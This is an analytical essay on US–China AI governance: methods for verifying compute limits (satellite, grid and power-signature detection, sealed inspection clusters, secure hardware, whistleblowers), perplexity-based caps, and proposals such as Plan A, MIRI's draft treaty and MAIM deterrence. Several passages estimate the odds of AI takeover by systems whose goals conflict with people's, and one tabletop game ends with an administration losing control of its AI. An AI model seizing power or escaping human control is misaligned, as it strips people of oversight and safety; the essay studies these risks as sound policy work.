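Data centres are large and need a power supply, so they are easier to detect than a new algorithm, which may fit in a short file or in a researcher's head. Most proposals therefore limit the amount of compute in a training run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart call this limit a proxy. They would prefer to ban dangerous AI directly, but think nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule. The proxy is imperfect because compute and chips are probably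 not enough to forecast capability accurately, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out.

### Finding the buildings and the chips

Researchers often measure compute in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for some 10,000 H100s. They can be identified mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to identify because a site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. These results are for sites that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000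 to 100,000 H100s.

Company records cover more chips but do not always show where they are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Of the 4.5 million chips whose owners it has not traced, about 1.1 million are attributed to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for.

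Even honest customs records omit smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000, according to Longterm Wiki. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement.

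### Searching the power grid

A company could also split a secret training run among many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how many inspections it would take to expose such a run in the United States. The smallest site in the paper has 16 H100s and uses about as much electricity as 20 households. It would stand out if it had its own meter, because few businesses use that much power day and night.

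Electricity companies already find loads of this size. BC Hydro, in Canada, compared the power entering its lines with the readings on customers' meters, which helped it cut electricity theft by more than 80 per cent. Cannabis growers at about 4,000 sites had done much of the stealing.

A site that shares a larger customer's meter is harder to spot, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. Parshall counts about 235,000 of them. If *k* hosts conceal part of the run and inspectors visit *n*, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

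chance = 1 − (1 − *n* / 235,000)^*k*

The next table gives Parshall's estimates of how many inspections are needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years. It gives the size of each run in arithmetic operations. Current proposals would ban runs above limits of 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

| Size of the hidden run | Sites of 16 chips needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year in the worst case |
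|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. The estimates assume that inspectors never overlook a hidden site they visit. If inspectors missed half of the hidden sites they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

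Parshall also assumes that the meter readings are honest. The method could therefore help the American and Chinese governments police their own companies, but a government hiding its own project could falsify the readings. Its rival would then need its own meters or the right to make thousands of visits a year. The United States and Russia carried out only 328 inspections under New START.

### Checking a training run without seeing the model

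Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. A developer could prove what it had trained without handing over the model. Proposals differ in detail, but the basic procedure has six steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model, along with the data and code that produced it.
2. It immediately gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the contents. Nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint, and any change to the file would give a different fingerprint, so the developer can't rewrite its records later.
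3. After training, the inspector picks some stretches between snapshots at random.
4. The developer loads the files for those stretches onto a small computer cluster that both sides have examined and sealed. The cluster checks the fingerprints, repeats the training and compares the result with the next snapshot.
5. The cluster can also test the finished model for dangerous abilities or search the data for forbidden material. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves it.
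6. The inspector checks that the declared work accounts for everything the data centre's chips could have done. Otherwise the developer could declare one run honestly and hide another beside it.

Inspectors can save work by repeating only a random sample of a run. This is good at exposing a large false declaration but could easily miss a small one. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats 60 of them. If the developer has lied about 50 stretches, the chance of catching at least one lie is about 95 per cent. If the developer has lied about only one, the chance is 6 per cent.

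The sixth step needs a measurement that the operator can't falsify. Training often alternates between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication between chips, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second, so a power meter outside the operator's control could detect it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested the idea on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs within five minutes.

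That test allowed a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute periods, or about three a day. Watching for a whole day allows a stricter limit of one false alarm in a thousand days. At that limit, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the best disguise the researchers found. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute. But monitoring 100 data centres would still produce a false alarm about every ten days, and other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

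Some proposals would make large-scale training physically difficult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, provides for continuous monitoring inside data centres and allows limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Training requires chips to exchange huge updates, while answering users mostly requires sending text. Sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take more than a day at 10 megabytes a second. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this safeguard.

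### What secure hardware would add

Without special hardware, an inspector must rely on the operator's records or on signals such as power use. The secure processors described earlier could instead sign a record of each AI chip's work as it happens. Signed records would leave less room for error than a power meter and could cover smaller training runs.

Neither country would trust a processor that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each country could supply its own processor, with all data passing through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, testing at that rate would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 5,000, the chance would exceed 99 per cent.

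Some of the technology needed to check compliance already exists. American companies such as Nvidia and Google, and China's Huawei, have built or announced chips that can protect data while processing it. But Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably break the current versions. Millions of chips already in use would also have to be replaced or fitted with extra devices.

### What researchers have tested

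Most of the promising results are for single components. The results for probes and counters come from work cited by Kimpson and colleagues.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Measurements | Distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy |
| Activity counters inside chips | Measurements | 98.2 per cent accuracy, but 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised work |
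| Power meter for a whole data centre | Simulation | At least 96 per cent detection, or 87 per cent over a day against the best disguise |
| Confidential safety tests | British government pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined | The tests ran, on hardware that may not be secure enough for rivals |
| Proof that a rack's memory is empty | First trial by the engineering company Amodo Design | Took about a day and apparently left over 100 terabytes unwiped |

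The last method would stop a data centre from secretly keeping the results of forbidden training. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo asks governments to support such tools. It therefore has a stake in the field, and deserves credit for publishing a disappointing result.

Nobody has built the complete system or shown that a cluster trusted by two hostile governments can check a frontier training run. Baker and colleagues list several missing parts, including tamper-proof enclosures and devices for intercepting the data that chips exchange. According to suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal, engineers have begun some of the work needed to restrict existing data centres to running finished models.

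### People who know too much to keep quiet

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that spreading a large training run over small sites would require tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each. It would be very hard to ensure that none of the technicians talked. (MIRI is an American research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence.)

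The strength of this safeguard depends on how many people know about a project and how willing they are to report it. If 500 people know and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 92 per cent. If only 20 know, the chance is about 10 per cent. If 500 know but are carefully chosen and frightened, so that each has a 0.05 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 22 per cent.

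The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. Its supposedly civilian part had a huge staff, yet the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected and exposed the programme. A secret AI project in either country could employ far fewer people.

### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about finding chips than Koopmanschap and Barten are. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote parts of Plan A.

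One and a half per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. By Parshall's figures, that many H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about seven weeks if their owner could use them together. A hidden project could therefore exceed even a generous limit on training runs long before it gained a decisive lead. The estimate of a decade holds only if a decisive lead requires much more compute than such a run and the hidden project does not find or steal much better methods.

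That decade is also far longer than the response window in Gan's model, which is a year at most. This is probably mainly because Gan's model lets both countries keep adding chips, while Plan A puts new chips under joint control. If so, tracking chips could do more to keep an agreement stable than better monitoring of how the chips are used.

Even with good estimates, governments would still have to decide how much hidden compute they could tolerate. War on the Rocks notes that in the 1963 test-ban talks, each side's proposed number of inspections reflected a political judgement about how much doubt its government could accept, and neither number came from a technical expert.

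### If dangerous models need less compute

A limit on compute becomes less useful as developers find more efficient methods. Parshall puts current algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take a twenty-seventh as many in three years. With the same chips, developers would need about 49 sites instead of 1,313, and the inspections needed would rise from about 270 a year to about 7,000. If an agreement slowed algorithmic progress to 50 per cent a year, a rate Parshall uses for a strict regime, inspectors would need to carry out only about 900 inspections a year.

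Baker and colleagues accept that no compute limit can hold back a given ability forever. But they think verification could let governments oversee the most advanced models long enough to understand new dangers and prepare defences. This reasoning supports a temporary agreement, but not a permanent ban. Governments could also gain more time by restricting compute-heavy algorithmic experiments, which are easier to detect than research in general.

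### If someone steals the model

A country could obey every limit on training and still obtain a forbidden model by stealing one, and checks on training would not reveal the theft. State hacking organisations can have more than 1,000 staff and can combine computer attacks with recruiting insiders and tampering with equipment, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*.

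An agreement could require developers to encrypt their models so that only approved chips can run them. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a model. The thief would still need many chips to use the model on a large scale, and inspectors could look for those chips. Small-scale use would probably escape inspectors and might be enough for a cyberattack.

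### If inspectors are spies

Inspection also faces the transparency-security trade-off. Proposed sealed clusters are meant to avoid it by letting out only a few bits of information. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

This protects models much better than ideas. If the cluster leaked 1,000 bits a second, copying a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but a few pages describing a better training method could leak in minutes. Both sides would therefore need to control the tests as well as the hardware. Data centre locations are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

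### What could be checked, and when

The AI Futures Project thinks the technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that rules on computing in data centres were not verifiable in 2025 but would be after five years of serious effort. The estimates differ partly because the AI Futures Project, in Plan A, expects the two countries to show each other much of what they are doing. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will want to keep their work secret, and that developers can train large models across many small sites. A reasonable range is therefore one to five years from when someone funds the work.

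The next table combines their ratings with the other evidence.

| Partial agreement | When the other side could check it | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every data centre above 10 megawatts | Now | A large site that a state deliberately hides |
| Switch off a named data centre | Now, with inspectors or a meter on site | Work in other places |
| Test publicly released models | Now | Models that developers keep to themselves |
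| Pool money or chips for joint research | Now | Separate secret research |
| Cap training runs in declared data centres | In one to five years | Hidden sites and stolen models |
| Test models before large-scale use, or ban certain training data | In one to five years | Small models and dangers that the tests miss |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond jointly | Perhaps in five years | Emergencies outside monitored data centres |
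| Limit research on algorithms | Only large experiments, in a few years | Most of the research |
| Limit AI in weapons | Very little now, and not much more in five years | Changes to a weapon's software |

A complete shutdown is much easier to check than a limit, because an inspector only has to confirm that the chips have no power, but it is also a much larger concession. Weapons are the hardest to check because they move, their software can change in minutes, and no armed force wants a rival to examine them.

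Apart from shutdowns, the agreements that can be checked now would do little to slow frontier AI directly. But declaring data centres and tracking new chips would make a later cap easier to check, because inspectors might later have to find any chip that goes unrecorded today.

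## Proposed agreements and their likely effects

Under the least demanding proposals, neither country would promise anything that the other had to verify. The most demanding would stop the race to superintelligence and put inspectors in both countries' data centres.

### Sharing methods without bargaining

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, proposes regular meetings between government technical experts. Each side would describe how it tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and how it reduces those risks. Neither side would have to do anything in exchange for the other's actions. The meetings would not cover chip controls or China's policy of releasing open-weight models.

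They cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent. They argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of these weapons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce it.

Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" and some on China's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues like AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for governments that barely trust each other.

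An exchange of safety methods would encourage precaution but would not directly slow the development of AI capabilities. Because it restricts no activity, it would not push development into other areas. It might speed up the race a little, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes the model easier to sell.

The two sides could exchange results from their tests for extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab has its own tests, and Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. But there is no public evidence yet that such an exchange has changed any developer's decision.

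### Keeping dangerous abilities from third parties

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most capable models away from "nonstate actors". This would count as slowing in the fourth sense, because criminals and terrorists would gain dangerous abilities later.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, since neither government wants knowledge of how to make such weapons to spread. The United States already has some experience to offer, as its nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024 and helped build filters that catch dangerous questions. Cyberattacks are a harder subject because each government suspects the other of carrying them out.

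Open-weight models are the weak point. Even if American companies block questions about pathogens, a terrorist can download a Chinese model and remove its safeguards, so protection depends on the least protected capable model. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to work together on making open models safer, but warn against pressing China to stop releasing them, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They may be right about Beijing's reaction, but the talks would then exclude the measure that would most slow the spread of these models.

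The best evidence for this kind of agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which seems to have kept nuclear weapons from third countries while the superpowers went on competing. But its inspectors could count nuclear material, and nobody can recall an AI model once people have copied it.

### Common tests and notice of large training runs

Singer wants the two governments to discuss how to test for extreme risks without revealing the prompts that make models disclose sensitive data or the specialist biology used in those prompts. A more demanding version would require models developed in either country to pass similar tests before release.

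Neither government is ready for that. According to the Asia Society paper, CAISI has most of the American government's expertise in testing models but cannot block a release, while the security agencies have more authority but less expertise. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The threshold for including a model is secret, so China could not copy it. China has no testing body with clear authority.

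Common tests would increase precaution, but their effect on speed would depend on whether a developer can train its next model during testing. If it can, a 30-day test delays each release by a month, but progress continues at the old rate. If it must wait to start training, and a generation normally takes six months, each generation takes seven, which slows progress by about 14 per cent. Tests required only before public release would also leave internal use unrestricted. A company could use an untested model to speed up its own research, which may be the most dangerous use.

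Giving notice of large training runs would mainly reduce the risk that the two countries misread each other. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce long-range missile launches at least 24 hours ahead, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. The European Union already requires developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a looser commitment to get in touch outside scheduled meetings when something extraordinary happens.

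Developers could avoid giving notice by keeping each run just below the threshold. If they give honest notice, a rival learns how large the next AI model will be, and the models of close races suggest that this could provoke a sprint. Reporting the run after it starts and giving only a broad size range would reduce that danger but make the notice less useful.

### A limit set by a score

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on a series of limits and need safeguards in place before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

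OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a yardstick eight days earlier. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Testers can then give it text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each fragment that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct fragment)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a better model scores lower on both. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, which means the model typically gave the correct fragment a probability of 37 per cent. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 per cent.

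A limit based on perplexity would account for gains from more efficient pretraining, unlike a limit on compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the testing organisation METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904. Yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan expects that if laboratories capped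 only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this displacement. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If that held for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity would cut progress from Epoch AI's 14 index points a year to about seven. Ivanov treats this halving as the most a cap could achieve, and doubts that the trend would hold once a cap had pushed all developers into the later stages of training.

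### Could a limit between companies bind states?

The OpenAI proposal is not yet binding. Each laboratory would adopt the limits for itself and measure its loss on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. The Rupture Brief notes that the OpenAI essays name no outside verifier. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September at "a real competitive cost", which suggests that a company can stop alone for a while but will not want to do it often.

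Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators in laboratories. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own risk teams. It also proposes measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A limit based on several measures would be harder to get round than one based on loss alone.

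Checking between the two countries would be uneven. American testers can measure the loss of a pretrained open-weight model without permission once a Chinese developer releases it, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models. The two governments would need a secret test text that neither country's developers had seen, and a sealed computer that both governments trusted to run the test. These measures would not help with a model whose existence a government concealed.

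A common ceiling would also require a larger concession from the United States than from China. If the United States reached the ceiling first and stopped, China could keep advancing until it drew level, and the American lead would be gone. A ceiling is therefore easier to propose in Beijing than in Washington, unless American leaders come to fear the next advance in AI more than they value being ahead.

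SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman has compared such arrangements to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals while that agency policed civilian nuclear energy. Still, a limit agreed between laboratories, like the White House accord with American companies, could make a president's promises to Beijing more credible.

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

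Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the announcement of the plan in July 2026, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives the main dates:

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries make a deal, declare their chips and stop all new training |
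| 2030 | Research restarts slowly, and developers publish nearly all of it |
| 2035 | Development pauses when AI matches the best human experts in every field |
| 2040 | A careful advance towards superintelligence begins |

Owners of more than 10,000 H100-equivalent chips would declare their chips first. Within a year, every company with more than about 2,800 would be accounted for. Inspectors from each country would visit the other's data centres and install devices that detect new training. By the end of the first year, each side would be confident that the other was hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute.

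Plan A would serve the first two meanings of slowing more fully than any other proposal described so far. It would work against the fourth, because publishing training methods would let dozens of companies in many countries catch up. Plan A accepts this because it considers a monopoly on powerful AI more dangerous than the spread of powerful AI. A secret project could also learn from the published research, so the open projects would move just fast enough to stay ahead of it.

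The plan's boldest feature responds to chips piling up during the slowdown. The 2,800-chip threshold is 0.001 per cent of the world's total, which implies about 280 million chips at the start. By 2034 the scenario has 60 billion, about 214 times as many. If the deal collapsed then, both countries could race much faster than before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. A faster race could hardly make things worse if disaster was already 99 per cent likely, but the extra chips could raise the risk dramatically if it was 10 per cent because a shortage of compute kept progress slow.

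Under a proposed agreement called "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, each within the other's reach. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received coded messages from the rival. If either side broke the deal, both would lose the chips they had added since it began.

By 2034 those would be more than 99 per cent of all chips, in an economy where AI and robots were taking over most work. A government might hesitate to destroy so much over a violation it was only fairly sure of, and a false alarm could do enormous damage. The threat therefore seems credible against an open rush to build superintelligence, but too destructive to be credible against smaller violations. The 2035 pause is also meant to last five years, whereas in the main example of Gan's model a pause remains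 worth keeping for about 19 months.

Astral Codex Ten argues that China might agree because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. In the scenario, the United States would get a larger share of the world's compute and robots than China, 35 per cent to 20.

### The plan's own estimates

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared Plan A with four alternatives, each starting in early 2029. Takeover means the seizure of power by AI whose goals conflict with people's. The last column shows the range of five authors' estimates.

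| Plan | Years from AI that automates coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's programme, then use the lead for safety | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading laboratory spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
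| D: race | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. The authors disagree mostly about how dangerous the race is. They put the chance of avoiding takeover at 70 to 81 per cent under Plan A, but their estimates under Plan D range from 10 per cent (Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project) to 55 per cent (Ryan Greenblatt). These figures imply that Kokotajlo thinks Plan A improves the odds over Plan D by at least 60 percentage points, and Greenblatt by at most 26. Whether such a deal is worth its drawbacks depends more on how dangerous the alternative is than on how well the deal would work.

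These estimates are also unstable. Greenblatt (2025) had put the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under a similar plan, while the lowest figure implied by any author's estimate for Plan A is 19 per cent. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo cited a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if the plan went ahead.

The only evidence beyond the authors' judgement comes from their own tabletop games. They have run about 100, of which about ten began with both countries already willing to make such a deal. These games went much better on average, but they skipped the hardest step, which is getting both countries to that point. In roughly two of them, the players capped compute without requiring open research, so safety research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the cap and lost control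 of its AI. The games cannot show how likely this outcome is, but they do show a real weakness of a compute cap alone, which is that it allows more time for safety research without ensuring that anyone does it.

Since July the team has moved towards favouring domestic regulation as a first step. According to Hamamoto, its suggestions for American law include requiring developers to use about 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers, and barring them from automating AI research with any model less than nine months old. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it, and he says this would slow China too.

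### Stopping before superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

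If MIRI's proposed treaty worked, it would slow AI capabilities more than any other proposal. Competition would move into secret projects and research on algorithms, so the treaty bans that research, although inspectors could barely verify compliance. MIRI's researchers believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

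The Plan A team calls a similar option Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A. A halt is simpler, so regulators without much expertise are less likely to get it wrong. But the team expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so. Until then, researchers would have only today's models to study, so the race would resume with less safety knowledge than under Plan A. The choice depends mostly on how long a deal between the countries could last and how much researchers can learn about safety from models that are not getting stronger.

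### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of restraint that requires no agreement. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could use anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and power plants. Fear of sabotage would keep each country from trying.

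IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
2. China will therefore sabotage the American project.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Each claim depends on the one before. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all three are true is only about 34 per cent. The third is especially doubtful, because a government that has just lost a data centre may want to retaliate.

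Timing is another problem. A state must act before its rival builds superintelligence, but it can't infer much about the rival's progress from the size of a data centre. It could act too late if the rival hides its progress, or attack a harmless project because of a rumour. Nuclear deterrence relied on a clearer signal, since no state could mistake a missile attack for commercial activity.

Sabotage would slow only the last stage of the race and would make a crisis more likely. It would also push competition into buried, scattered and better-defended sites, which would undermine the most practical form of verification. A government that expects attacks has good reason to leave some data centres off its declared list, because an attacker could use the list to choose targets.

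The best argument for deterrence is that it requires no trust and could help enforce a treaty. Plan A's compute destruction relies on deterrence, but both countries would agree in advance on what could be destroyed and why. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also allow for "carefully crafted" deterrence alongside cooperation, though they count preventive war among the main dangers of racing. Threats seem safer when they are tied to a known rule than when each government has to guess what its rival will tolerate.

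### How likely is a deal?

The five authors who estimated the chance of Plan A put it at 3 to 15 per cent, while the 80,000 Hours summary gives 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. If Lifland's figures are right and the alternative is a race, a 3 to 15 per cent chance of Plan A lowers the overall risk of takeover by 1.4 to 7 percentage points. That would be a large benefit for humanity, but the plan is too unlikely to rely on.

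The authors have a track record in forecasting AI but not diplomacy. By their own grading, AI progressed in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. They rate a race as more likely than their plan, although as its advocates they might be expected to overstate its chances. Kokotajlo says people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years.

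A modest arrangement is much more likely. According to the Asia Society paper, a process of at least one to two years would probably produce a mix of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow measures on cyber and biological risks.

Support for broader measures has grown inside the laboratories. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees had signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki. The Decoder points out that they want the ability to slow down if necessary but do not call for a pause. Because the signatories were self-selected, the statement is not a survey, and it provides no evidence about opinion in Chinese companies or among the public in either country.

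### Do small steps help or hinder larger ones?

Critics of small steps fear that news of cooperation on AI safety might make voters and officials worry less, even though the race has not slowed. The United States neglected its navy in the 1920s, which gives the objection some support. The US government has shown little sign of such complacency so far, since it tightened chip rules weeks after agreeing to the AI dialogue. Shared tests carry more of this risk than a hotline does, because a model that passed would have both governments' approval even if the tests had missed a problem.

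Another fear is that small steps weaken political support for larger ones. The best example is the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, which eased public pressure for a complete ban by ending the fallout. A small step has this effect only if it removes the harm that people can see. Exchanging AI testing methods would not do that, but a successful campaign against AI-assisted crime might, if it calmed the public while laboratories continued to automate their own research.

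Officials' time may be scarcer than political will. According to the Asia Society paper, Bessent leads the talks with a small staff and from a department with little background in AI. CAISI's few experts would have to support almost any agreement. Working on a minor protocol would leave officials less time to prepare to verify a limit.

Supporters reply that small steps build trust. MacCarthy and Schonander expect red lines to become possible only after a gradual process of this kind. But a step builds trust only if a government that secretly planned to race would be less willing to take it than one that planned to show restraint. In an example with invented numbers, Washington sees a 40 per cent chance that Beijing would honour mutual restraint.

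| Step Beijing is asked to take | Chance that a restrained China accepts | Chance that a racing China accepts | Washington's estimate if Beijing accepts | If Beijing refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend talks on testing | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |
| Let inspectors count chips in its largest data centres | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |

Talks would barely change Washington's estimate of the probability that China wants restraint, because almost any government would attend. An agreement to count chips could raise that estimate well above the one-half needed for restraint in the first stag hunt. It could also backfire, because a Chinese government that wanted restraint might still refuse for fear of spies.

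Most of the small steps now proposed would require little of either government, and their supporters want to keep it that way. Singer rejects any deal that trades American chips for Chinese safety commitments, and MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading concessions at all. Leaving chips out keeps the talks from collapsing over them, but it also excludes what Beijing most wants from Washington. Such talks can train the officials and develop the tests that a larger agreement would need, but they give neither government much reason to sign one.
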